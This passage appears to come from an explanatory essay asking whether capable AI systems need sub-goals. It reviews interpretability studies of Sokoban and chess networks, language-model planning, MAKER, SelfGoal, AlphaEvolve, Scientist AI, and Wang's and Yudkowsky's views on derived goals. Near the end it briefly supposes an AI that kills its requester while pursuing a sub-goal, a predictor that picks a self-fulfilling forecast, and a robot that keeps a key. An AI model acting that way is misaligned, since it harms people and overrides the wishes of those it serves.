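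#### Which sub-goals guide the network?

These levels were simple, with three of the four boxes next to a target in each box level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used standard difficult levels instead. Its best probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. It also tested probes for which box the network would deal with next and which target it would fill next. In the table, F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false predictions. In the last column, an intervention is successful if it worked for any of the alternatives that didn't obviously make the puzzle unsolvable.

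| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that worked on average | In the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A person watching the game would probably name "deal with this box next" as the first sub-goal. A probe can predict the next box about as well as it can predict the player's direction, but changing the corresponding activity rarely changes what the network does. On this evidence, the activity only correlates with the next box.

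But a failed intervention is weak evidence, because the probe may have found the wrong activity. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same network without relying on probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Many channels have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will move right". Editing the channels for the player's direction changed the network's action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent using the earlier probe. Researchers may yet find activity that encodes the next box and does guide the network.

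The highest score, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that only encode the next action, so a high score alone is not enough to identify a sub-goal. Editing the channels for box movement worked in 86.3 per cent of cases.

The 2025 study also shows how the network builds its routes. Some learned connections start a route next to each box and each target. Others extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which can spread back along a route and cancel it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to help the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solve a level on a 40-by-40 board. They made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

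Extending a route backwards from a target closely resembles goal derivation. To get a box onto the target, it helps to have the box on the square next to it, and to get it there, it helps to have it on the square before that. The network's rules for extending routes are fixed once training ends. NARS's inference rules are also fixed, and both systems apply their rules to new situations. The network also drops bad means. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on it in a 2024 study and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one.

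I think this is a clear case of a network representing sub-goals that nobody built it to have. The network also depends on them. When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by only 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the 37 other channels, but by 41.3 per cent when they did it to a random 37 of the route channels.

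This supports the claim that sub-goals are useful in practice, but damaging a network that relies on them doesn't show that a different network couldn't learn to do without them. The design may also favour this solution, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and its connections link neighbouring squares, which makes routes easy to build. The same kinds of channel appeared in four other independently trained networks of this design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without this kind of memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

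### Chess

Chess networks can look as though they have long-term goals. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of "long-term planning" in which a network finds a famous king walk by grandmaster Nigel Short. The network could do this without representing any aim for the king, just as the program in Dennett's example had no aim of getting its queen out early.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but the researchers removed the search. The network then evaluates a position in a single pass and gives a probability for each legal move. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network could solve but a weaker version could not.

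In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers slightly changed each position in a way that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activity for one square from the altered version into the original. If this made the network less likely to choose the correct move, the original activity for that square must have contained something the network needed.

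The square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Copying its activity reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and any square the researchers had altered, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to cut 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

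The network therefore uses information about a position two moves ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this behavior varies greatly with the position.

This is good evidence that the network predicts future states and uses them, but it isn't evidence of a sub-goal. The intervention removed information that made the first move look good. The researchers didn't give the network a new target, such as a rook on a different square, and test whether it would find a first move that prepared for it. A network that judged each first move by the positions it leads to, as AIXI does, would react the same way without adopting any later position as a target. Jenner and colleagues note that they chose unusually complex positions,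 so the network may rely less on looking ahead in ordinary ones.

Looking ahead doesn't always determine the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which the same network finds the correct move partway through its calculation but outputs another. Some of the correct moves give immediate checkmate. The network still represents the winning sequence, and this still affects the probability of the correct move, but the last layers favour safer moves. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

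This doesn't rule out a sub-goal in those positions, since a competing consideration can override one, as when NARS holds back from breaking the door. But it shows that finding a planning mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

#### Strong play without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that may seem to be a counterexample to the claim that sub-goals are necessary. The network has 270 million weights and was trained to estimate how good each legal move is. It simply plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, nearly all of which began from positions that were not in its training data.

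The network has no search program attached to it, but it may still have learned to look ahead internally, since Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. Showing that it plays well without representing sub-goals would require a careful examination of its internals, which this study didn't attempt.

The network was also trained on the results of search. Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, generated the training data by evaluating about 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time. As with the lookup table, search may be needed to produce the system even if the finished system doesn't search.

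When the network is winning easily, several moves may get the top score, so it can switch from one way of winning to another and occasionally fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. This weakness resembles what Bratman would expect of a player that never commits to a plan, and a player that adopted one particular checkmate as a sub-goal would not have it. A simpler explanation is that the training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, however many moves it would take. Giving faster checkmates a higher value might solve the problem without any commitment to a plan.

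### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes planned the rhyme in a couplet before writing the second line. In an example that TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes, the first line ended with "grab it", and activity for the word "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and its basic training is to predict what comes next, so it could have started the second line with no ending planned and looked for a rhyme when it got there.

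At the line break, the researchers then suppressed the activity for the planned word and added activity for a different one. This changed how the line ended, but doing the same at other points had no effect. They concluded that the model chooses the ending first and then writes the words that lead up to it.

If so, ending the line with "rabbit" is a represented sub-goal, because the model writes the rest of the line to reach it and it serves the goal of writing a rhyming couplet. The sub-goal is modest, since it is only a few words ahead. The result comes from one model, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts researchers have tested.

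*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two stages. In forward planning, a representation of the rhyme appears at the end of the first line. In backward planning, the model chooses words in the second line that make the rhyme easier to reach. Backward planning matters more for identifying a sub-goal, because a model could predict its ending without writing towards it. Using rhymes and questions with particular intended answers, the study reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

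Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, cast doubt on how widespread such planning is. They tested three families of language models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and it worked better in larger models. But interventions showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that activity. Changing it had almost no effect in the other models, which kept using the rhyme word in the first line.

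Probes alone would have suggested that all of these models plan their rhymes at the line break. For most of them, the activity there only correlates with the rhyme. They may still form a target later in the line, but to the extent that they rhyme well, they don't need one from the start. This is some evidence that sub-goals aren't necessary in practice, although only for a very simple task. The models can look back at the first line whenever they need a rhyme, whereas a Sokoban player can't undo a bad push.

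### A theorem about general agents

A mathematical proof could show that every capable agent must have some internal feature, which experiments on particular networks can't do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The model consists of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

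#### The assumptions

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The probability that an action will lead from one state to another never changes.

The agent is any rule that returns an action given a goal and the history so far. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, either immediately or eventually. More complex goals consist of several of these in order, or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of items in its longest sequence. For example, a robot that must either mend a machine in three set steps or find an engineer has a goal of depth 3.

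For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is the maximum failure rate. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

#### The idea of the proof

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices in a series of specially designed bets. In a simplified version, a robot can pull a drawer that sometimes sticks, and we want to learn how likely the drawer is to open. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a blue button and then have the drawer open at most *r* times in ten pulls, or press a red button and then have it open more than *r* times. The robot can't affect the drawer's chances, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

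Suppose the drawer opens 70 per cent of the time. If *r* is 6, the chance of more than six openings is about 65 per cent, so the best choice is red. If *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so the best choice is blue. By trying each value of *r*, we can see that the robot switches to blue at 7 and infer that the drawer opens about seven times in ten. If we repeat this for every state and action, we can recover a model of the whole environment without looking inside the robot.

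More pulls give a more precise estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.2, an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 must have a model that gives this probability to within about 0.11. At depth 5,001, the maximum error is about 0.011. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. But the formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent needs no model to be perfect at goals it has to achieve with its next action.

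They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

#### Why this doesn't establish sub-goals

This result is the closest thing to a proof that general intelligence requires a particular internal feature. It starts from what an agent can achieve and applies however the agent works or was trained, so it rules out a general agent that succeeds by reacting, without learning how its environment behaves. It also shows that a capable agent has the information needed to form the beliefs it would use to derive goals.

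Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model of its environment, but they say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses the model for planning. Their result therefore doesn't show that the agent uses the model to derive goals. A lookup table that covered every goal would meet their conditions, and we could recover a model of the environment from it, even though the table wouldn't derive anything.

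The theorem involves sub-goals, but the tester supplies them. If the tester tells a robot to get the key and then open the door, getting the key is part of the goal the robot receives. Wang asks whether a robot told only to open the door must derive the goal of getting the key. The goal "eventually open the door" has a depth of 1, however many actions it takes, and the formula gives no useful limit at that depth.

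The assumptions also differ from Wang's. The environment is fixed and fully visible, and the agent must be competent at every goal up to a certain depth, whereas Wang's system has insufficient knowledge and resources and may face new kinds of task in a changing environment and fail at many of them. A theorem that answered Wang's question would have to give the agent only its final goal, limit its memory and computing time, and prove that the agent can't succeed often enough without representing intermediate targets of its own.

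## Machine designs that might do without sub-goals

A single capable design without sub-goals would refute the claim that limited systems need them, and there are several candidates. Some systems only make predictions, and some map observations directly to actions. Others receive tasks that people have already split into parts, or find solutions by trying variations and keeping the best. None of these has an obvious place for sub-goals. But a design may lack them only because a designer, a user or a training process has already done the work that sub-goals would do.

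### Systems that only predict

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. Its world model produces theories about causes and effects, favouring those that are short and fit the data. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The system starts afresh with each question, so it cannot carry a goal from one question to the next. Bengio and his co-authors want it to be highly intelligent but with very little ability to affect the world and no preferences about what happens there.

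A system like Scientist AI would often have to describe sub-goals. Suppose Anna is locked out of her shed, and someone asks Scientist AI what she will do next. It gives a probability of 0.9 that she will look for the key. The system may well encode Anna's sub-goal internally, but it does not pursue that sub-goal. If the key is missing, Anna will look for another way in, whereas Scientist AI will only make a different prediction the next time someone asks. If researchers changed its internal state to represent Anna as wanting a crowbar, its answer would change, but it still wouldn't try to get one.

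The difference matters less once someone acts on the answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could write a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent with a certain goal would do, carries out the answer, and feeds back what happened. "Find the key" would then be a represented sub-goal of the combined system, which the predictor derives and the program pursues.

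#### Choosing what to work out

A predictor with limited computing power can't consider every theory, so something has to choose what to compute next, and this choice looks goal-directed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider the similar objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments, ask targeted questions and use tools such as databases, which programs often do in loops that resemble planning. They reply that people can put such choices into separate, inspectable code, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. A learned component could choose which tools to use, but its training should reward it for making predictions more accurate, not for any effect on the world.

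This reply is about safety, and it is a stronger argument on that point than it is for the system having no sub-goals. If the separate code looks up a drug's side effects to answer whether the drug is safe, finding out the side effects is a sub-goal, much like the novice's aim of finding out whether an appliance is plugged in. The system still has that sub-goal, even though it is outside the predictor.

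Choosing what to compute doesn't always involve a sub-goal, though. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer suggests statements that bear on the question, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. A trained Explainer could produce useful suggestions automatically, without aiming at anything. But if the system then identified a doubtful step in the outline and worked on it, settling that step would be a sub-goal.

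The 2025 paper suggests choosing scientific experiments by how much information they are likely to provide. Suppose two theories are equally probable. An experiment certain to reveal which is right provides 1 bit of information. If a positive result is 80 per cent likely under one theory and 20 per cent likely under the other, the experiment provides about 0.28 bits on average. The system would propose informative experiments more often, and people would carry them out.

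Scoring experiments this way requires no sub-goals, but the people who carry out the experiments still have to form some. Building a telescope reveals nothing about a star until someone looks through it, so a system that scored each action separately would give building one a low score. If the system instead scored building the telescope and observing the star as a single experiment, astronomers would have to divide that experiment into sub-goals.

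The predictor could also use an answer as a means to an end. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer. Answers of 10 per cent and 90 per cent would both come true, since the first would discourage everyone and the second would attract money and effort. A predictor that preferred successful companies could choose the higher figure to bring about success. Heitzig would remove this choice by making the predictor report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule fixes in advance.

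Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the separate code. They argue that the predictor is unlikely to acquire preferences of its own because its training never rewards predictions for their consequences. That argument concerns goals about the outside world, and it doesn't rule out internal targets that help the network calculate an accurate answer. The Sokoban networks formed sub-goals because these helped them do what their training rewarded.

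Scientist AI could be very general, since people could ask it about anything they can put into words. Under definitions of intelligence based on how well a system achieves goals, however, the predictor alone would get credit only for goals that involve just answering questions. Scientist AI is also still a proposal. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the component that turns raw text into training data but gives no complete algorithm for it. So Scientist AI is not yet a working counterexample to the claim that sub-goals are necessary in practice.

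### Networks that answer in a single pass

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all parts of a text together through a fixed number of layers. A longer text adds more parallel computation but no more layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a transformer can therefore do a vast amount of parallel computation but only a limited amount of serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

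*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) demonstrates this limit with a simple puzzle. The network is given the arrows that make up two separate chains, along with a starting point on one of them, and has to name the last point on that chain. The paper shows that if two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in a single pass for chains of every length. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only moderately with the input. The circuits for NC¹ can get deeper as the input gets longer. Most experts believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place single-pass transformers inside TC⁰.

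Even so, a network need not be limited to following one arrow per layer. Suppose each round of computation follows every point's current link, then the link from there, and stores the result as that point's new link. After one round each link reaches two arrows ahead, after two rounds four, and after ten rounds 1,024, so eleven rounds are enough for a chain of 2,000 arrows. The theoretical limit applies to inputs that can grow without end, so it doesn't show that any particular task of a fixed size is beyond a deep enough network.

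#### What written steps add

A transformer can get round the limit by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each symbol it writes starts another pass through all the layers, and each pass can use everything written so far. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this helps an idealised transformer. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, and the claim about one-way streets assumes that two further classes of problem differ, as most experts believe.

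| Number of written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little more, and it still can't always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading the input once |
| Up to some fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

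Adding steps continues to expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that if a transformer already has at least *n* steps, raising the budget to even a slightly higher power lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. For example, it can solve more problems with a budget proportional to *n*^1.01 than with a budget proportional to *n*. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a related result, that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* steps.

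Experiments fit the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers on problems that required combining a long series of operations in the right order, like tracking a ball under one of several cups while someone keeps swapping them. With written steps, the networks were always right, however long the input. When the researchers erased the steps, the networks did no better than chance. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models, where written reasoning helped only on tests that demand a lot of serial computation, and not on tasks in TC⁰.

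#### Are written steps sub-goals?

The theory shows that some problems require intermediate results, but an intermediate result need not be a sub-goal. Suppose a network tracks a ball as three cups are shuffled, writing "left, middle, middle, right". Each word records where the ball is, and moving the ball there is not a goal of the network. Changing one word would change the later words, but only as changing a belief about the ball's position would.

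A model that writes "first I need the speed of the train" may be setting a sub-goal. If someone changes "speed" to "length" and the model then works out the length, the sentence represented a sub-goal. If the model still works out the speed, the sentence was only commentary. A long chain of thought can contain many sub-goals or none, because a transformer with enough steps can carry out a procedure that sets sub-goals, one that follows fixed rules, or one that compares complete plans as AIXI does.

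A single-pass network that controls a robot can also work without writing anything down, because it runs again before every action and its input shows the results of its earlier actions. When the robot spells FRUITCAKE with blocks, the unfinished tower shows how much of the word is done. The limit on serial computation then applies to each action rather than to the whole task. This works less well in Sokoban, where a player who doesn't think several moves ahead can get stuck.

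A single-pass policy could be quite general if its training covered a wide range of situations and its tasks rarely required planning far ahead. Much of the splitting of tasks would have happened during training, and the finished network might still represent sub-goals internally. The known limits of single-pass networks are a reason for a capable machine to use intermediate results, but they don't show that it has to set itself targets.

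### Tasks that arrive already split

A system could also avoid deriving sub-goals if someone else divides the task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* discs, so their 20-disc version took 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading language models had usually succeeded with up to five or six discs and failed completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, made every move correctly, although it used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

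MAKER treats each move as a separate task. A fresh copy of the model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of discs. It returns the next move and the new arrangement, which MAKER passes to the next copy. MAKER discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of faulty reasoning. At least three copies work on each move, and MAKER accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other.

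If a copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, an answer that must lead by *k* votes will be the right one with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

The table shows what this implies for the whole puzzle if each copy makes one mistake in 1,000, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers.

| Required lead | Chance of error on each move | Chance of a perfect solution |
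|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not always true. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and in the wrong answers the paper reproduces, the model had misread which disc was on top of a peg.

Splitting the task helped here because it made errors correctable, which is a separate benefit from reducing search. A copy that had to produce 10,000 moves at once would almost never get them all right. By the paper's formula, a reliable solution would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each copy had to produce that many moves.

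The researchers supplied the decomposition. They decided that each task would be a single move, and they put the same strategy in every prompt:

1. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

With two discs, these rules move the small disc to the middle peg, the large disc to the last peg, and the small disc on top of it. They work for any even number of discs. They remove the sub-goals that a player would usually form, such as clearing the smaller discs off the largest one. A copy of the model can make the right move without being given the move's purpose.

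The result therefore shows that a system can complete an extremely long task without deriving sub-goals if it has a good enough rule. It is weak evidence about whether a general system could do without them, since most tasks don't come with such a rule. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested how well models carry out a strategy separately from how well they find one. They note that models most often suggest this same strategy when not given one, but it is a standard solution that a model could have memorized in training.

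Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version of MAKER, in which the model splits up the task itself. Some copies of the model divide a problem into two simpler ones and specify how to combine the answers, and other copies vote on the proposed divisions. With enough votes, this version solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. The system had to derive its own sub-tasks to become more general.

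#### Agents that write their own task lists

Many current agents derive their own sub-tasks as a matter of course. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can write a to-do list for a long job and update it as they work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SelfGoal*, describe an earlier agent that makes this process explicit. Suppose it is bidding in an auction and its goal is to make the most profit. It proceeds as follows:

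1. It asks a language model what sub-goals it can derive from the main goal, and stores the answers as branches of a tree.
2. At each turn, it picks the sub-goals that seem most useful in the current situation. If money is tight, it might pick "watch for bargains".
3. It adds these to its instructions and chooses an action.
4. It splits the chosen sub-goals into more specific ones in light of what happened, leaving out any that are too similar to those it already has.

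Yang and colleagues tested this agent on four games, including an auction and a bargaining game, with seven language models. It beat ReAct, an agent that reasons before acting but doesn't keep a tree of sub-goals, in 27 of the 28 comparisons. It beat all four rival methods in 26 of them, although sometimes only by a tiny margin. Two of those rivals learn from experience instead of splitting up the goal.

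This is fairly good evidence that explicit sub-goals helped the language models of 2024. It doesn't show that a stronger model would need a separate tree, since such a model might form the same sub-goals in its ordinary reasoning or do well without them. Unlike in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, Yang and colleagues designed a procedure for deriving sub-goals and the agent derived the particular ones itself, so it could use the same procedure in games that have little in common.

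### Variation and selection

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs through repeated variation and selection. People provide a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. Language models suggest changes, the test scores the results, and AlphaEvolve keeps promising versions to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. Later systems such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve use the same basic loop.

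Suppose such a system is trying to make a program faster. Version 12 takes ten seconds, version 40 takes eight, and version 95, which builds on version 40, takes five. Version 40 was a stepping-stone to version 95, but it was not a sub-goal, because nothing in the system aimed at it before it existed. The system kept it because it scored well.

The designers built in a general expectation that good versions tend to lead to better ones, so the system builds on version 40. It may even keep some weaker versions because they are unusual and could lead somewhere new. One might object that this expectation is a sub-goal, but it doesn't give the system any particular intermediate version to aim for.

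The score itself can contain sub-goals, however. For example, a search might try to open a lock with ten dials, each with ten digits. If the test shows only whether the lock is open, the search may need ten billion tries. If the test counts how many dials are right, the search can change one dial at a time, keep any change that raises the score, and open the lock within 91 tries. Whoever wrote the second test split the task into ten parts. A score such as running time doesn't divide the task, but selection can still make gradual progress if small changes often make a program a little faster.

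Selection by score, like natural selection, can't favour a change for what it will make possible later. If reorganising a program slows it down at first, a system that selects only by score will usually discard the reorganised version, unless the system keeps a varied enough set of programs for that version to survive.

AlphaEvolve doesn't rely on selection alone, because its language models can reason about which changes to make. A model might reduce the program's memory use so that the program can process more data at once, which would make reducing memory use a sub-goal. Making changes at random would avoid such sub-goals, but the system would probably have to test far more versions. AlphaEvolve is not a clear example of a capable system without sub-goals, even though its stepping-stones are not sub-goals.

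These systems can work on any problem for which people can write a fast, reliable automatic test. That includes much of programming and mathematics, but not tasks where failed attempts do real damage or where nobody can score the result quickly. A system in Wang's conditions often has to act before it can test thousands of alternatives.

### Where the decomposition happens

For each design, the table shows where the decomposition (the division of a task into parts) comes from and whether the running system still has sub-goals of its own.

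| Design | Where the decomposition happens | Does the running system have its own sub-goals? | How general could it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI answering questions | The user, who decides what to ask and how to act on the answers | None about the outside world, if the design works, but perhaps some about what to work out | Any question that people can put into words |
| Scientist AI inside a program that acts | Written output: the predictor's answers | Yes | Potentially very general |
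| Single-pass policy | Training | Perhaps, if training produced them | Limited by its training and by how far ahead it must think before each action |
| Network that writes out its reasoning | Written output, as well as training | Often, but a record of results is not a sub-goal | Potentially very general |
| MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi | The designers | No derived ones | One puzzle |
| Agents that write their own task lists | Written output | Yes | A wide range of tasks |
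| AlphaEvolve and similar systems | Selection, the designers' score, and the language model's written output | Not the stepping-stones, but perhaps in the language model's reasoning | Problems with a fast automatic test |

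## Whether derived goals stay in the service of the original goal

An agent that writes its own task list adds each item because it expects the item to help with the job its user set. Wang thinks every intelligent system will end up with some sub-goals that outlast their purpose or even start to work against it, which he calls goal alienation. Others think a system can prevent this by making the value of each sub-goal depend on the goal it came from.

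### Wang on goal alienation

In *The self-organization of goals*, part of his online book, Wang starts from "functional autonomy", an idea he credits to Allport (1937). As Wang uses the term, a derived goal becomes autonomous when the system processes it independently, just like the goal it came from. Alienation is a later stage, when achieving the derived goal does little for the original goal or even hinders it. For example, someone might take up chess to make friends, then turn down invitations in order to study openings.

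Wang gives three reasons why a limited system will let its derived goals become independent of their parent goals, the ones they were derived from. First, remembering where every goal came from and taking this into account each time would be very inefficient, if possible at all. Second, a derived goal may stay useful after its parent goal is gone, because it serves other goals or the same need returns. Third, the system's knowledge is incomplete, so it can't be sure whether a derived goal still has value just by checking what happened to the parent goal.

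Wang thinks alienation produces much of what people admire in one another. Art, music and games were probably once means to other ends, and people now enjoy them for their own sake, as many high achievers enjoy their work. He accepts that someone could build a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones. But he thinks it would be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer, and concludes that to ban alienation "means to ban intelligence".

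He also warns that a system may believe B is a step towards A when achieving B will make A impossible. This is a different problem from forgetting the original goal. A gardener who waters a cactus every day to keep it alive may kill it. She remembers why she is watering it, so she needs more accurate beliefs about cacti rather than a better record of her goals.

### Yudkowsky's alternative

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described a design in which sub-goals have no value of their own. The AI's only top-level goal would be to act in ways that people would recognise as friendly. Everything else would get its value from the system's predictions about what it would lead to. In one of his examples, an event has a value of 14.81 and a second event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the second is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29.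 If the value of the first falls to 10.06, the value of the second falls to 8.35. If the first becomes worthless, so does the second, unless it also leads to something else the system wants.

Value doesn't always pass from a goal down a whole chain of sub-goals. Suppose that breaking a glass case usually gets a robot a key, and that having the key usually lets it open a door, but that breaking this case sets off an alarm that bolts the door. Breaking the case then gets no value from the goal of opening the door, even though each step usually works. A system that only multiplied probabilities along the chain would wrongly assign it value.

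Yudkowsky regards sub-goals as stored shortcuts. He thinks a system with enough computing power could do without them and judge each action directly by how well it serves the top-level goal. He agrees with Wang that sub-goals are useful because resources are limited, but he doesn't think this has to make them independent of the top-level goal. The system could use quick local rules to form a plan, then check the full path from sub-goal to top-level goal once, just before acting. It could also record where its shortcuts came from and cancel them when their purpose disappears. He claims that a well-designed system like this would never be more than 1 per cent slower than one that attaches value to sub-goals by association, but reports no measurements to support the figure.

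Yudkowsky wants to avoid "subgoal stomp", in which pursuing a sub-goal damages the goal it was meant to serve. For instance, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn the solar system into computers and kill the person who asked. This could happen because the AI didn't look far enough ahead, or because its designer made solving the problem its final goal when it was only a means to something else. He also mentions sub-goals that are out of date because a change to a higher-level goal has not reached them yet. These come closest to Wang's alienated goals.

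A later wiki page, *Subgoal Stomp*, uses the term for a sub-goal that replaces the original goal, as when someone seeks money for a better life and ends up caring only about money. This is much closer to alienation. The page also includes human motives that evolution favoured because they spread genes, but people never derived these motives from a goal of spreading their genes. The money example fits better because the person first wanted money as a means to a better life.

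### When the parent goal is dropped

Suppose a robot's goal is for a shed door to be open, and it has derived the sub-goal of holding the key. It is standing next to the key when its owner says she no longer needs the door open. In the earlier NARS example, holding the key scored 0.25, enough for the robot to pursue it. In Yudkowsky's design, if an open door is worth 10 and holding the key gives a 90 per cent chance of getting the door open, holding the key is worth 9.

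| | Ordinary subroutine | Yudkowsky's design | NARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner cancels the request | The subroutine ends with the routine that called it | The key's value falls from 9 to 0, and the robot leaves it | The key's score stays at 0.25 for now, and the robot picks it up |
| She changes her mind an hour later | The program starts again | The robot derives the sub-goal again and goes back for the key | The robot already has the key |
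| A neighbour comes to borrow the key | The key is on the desk | The key is on the desk | The robot has the key and may not want to give it up |

NARS might not keep the sub-goal for long. The sub-goal could lose priority to other tasks, or NARS could infer that the cancelled request makes the key less desirable. But nothing in the system guarantees that either will happen before NARS acts.

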